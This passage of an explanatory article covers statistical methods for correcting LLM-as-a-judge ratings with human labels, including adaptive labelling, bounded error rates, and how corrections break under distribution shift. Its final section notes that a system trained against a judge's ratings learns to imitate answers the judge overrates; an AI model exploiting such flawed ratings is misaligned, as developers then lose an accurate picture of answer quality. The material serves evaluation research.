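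The resulting sample is deliberately unrepresentative, so the method weights each label by 1 divided by the item's chance of selection. A label on an item with a 20% chance counts five times, because it also represents four similar unlabelled items. Every item must have some chance of selection, and the researcher must record it. The method also lets the researcher check the interval after every label and stop when it is narrow enough. Stopping this way with an ordinary confidence interval would make it miss the true value more often than its stated error rate.

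On Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. But a researcher who fixes the sample size in advance needs at most about 384 random labels, and no model, for an ordinary 95% interval of that width. Being able to stop at any time therefore requires many more labels, and is worthwhile only when the researcher can't choose a sample size beforehand. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends adaptive labelling to rankings, where earlier votes determine which pair of chatbots people compare next.

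### Limiting the model's possible error rates

With few labels, the estimates of q₁ and q₀ can be implausible. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit each error rate to a range based on the labelled items. They then look for the combination of true share and error rates within those ranges that makes the observed labels most probable.

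In estimates of how often one model misclassified toxic comments and how often another gave unsafe answers, the limits cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Dividing the items into groups by the judge's confidence, with separate limits for each group, cut it by up to about 30%. These reductions are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 40% more labels, and were largest when labels were scarce.

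Limiting the error rates introduces some bias. If a fixed limit excludes the true error rate, the estimate stays wrong no matter how many items the researcher adds. Shen and colleagues reduce this risk by narrowing the ranges as labels accumulate. They use a 75% interval by default, so a range will quite often miss the true value. The method therefore makes most sense for a small sample where a slightly biased answer is better than a very noisy one.

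### What breaks the corrections

All the corrections assume that the model's errors on the labelled items are representative of its errors on the unlabelled ones. If the company's staff label only short, easy answers, they won't measure the model's errors on longer or harder ones. The labellers also have to come from the target population.

A change in the items can invalidate a correction based on old labels. Suppose next month's questions are harder and people approve 30% of the answers, while q₁ and q₀ stay at 0.9 and 0.7. The model will approve 48%. Subtracting last month's average difference of 9 points gives 39%, but the error-rate formula gives the correct 30%. Lee and colleagues prefer that formula for this reason, despite its larger margin of error.

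The advantage disappears if the error rates change too, which is likely when the answers come from a different system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers (q₀ + q₁ − 1 = 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38).

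| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 4.8 | |
| Uncorrected ratings | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error-rate correction, same rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate correction, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Using the same error rates for every system made the comparison worse than leaving the ratings uncorrected, and the interval was narrow despite the error. With separate labels for each system, prediction-powered inference identified the better system, but its interval still did not contain the true lead. Fiedler recommends reporting q₀ + q₁ − 1 for each system, and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between systems. Training against the ratings also changes the items being rated, so labels collected before training can't be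 relied on to correct ratings made afterwards.

If the researcher switches to a different model, or the provider updates the model under the same name, the old correction no longer applies. The human labels can still be used as long as the items are the same kind. The researcher can run the new model on the labelled items and calculate a new correction without paying for more labels.

### Why the individual ratings stay wrong

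A corrected average doesn't show which ratings are wrong. Of the company's 10,000 answers, people would approve about 5,333. The model approves 4,800 of those and another 1,400 that people would reject, for a total of 6,200. The correction lowers the total to about 5,333 but can't identify the 1,400, so it doesn't help the customers who receive them.

The same is true of numerical ratings. Suppose people rate three answers 5, 3 and 1, and the model rates them 3, 4 and 5. The model's average is one point too high. Subtracting 1 from each of its ratings gives 2, 3 and 4, which corrects the average, but the answer people rated lowest still has the highest rating. A system trained to produce highly rated answers would learn to write more like that one, with or without the correction. Subtracting a different amount for each group of answers, such as long and short ones, corrects each group's average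 but leaves the order within each group unchanged.

To improve the reward, the developer must improve the individual ratings, for example by training the judge on human labels. A corrected average can still help the developer decide when to stop training. If people label a fresh random sample of the system's answers at regular intervals, the developer can estimate the average human rating each time and stop when it begins to fall.
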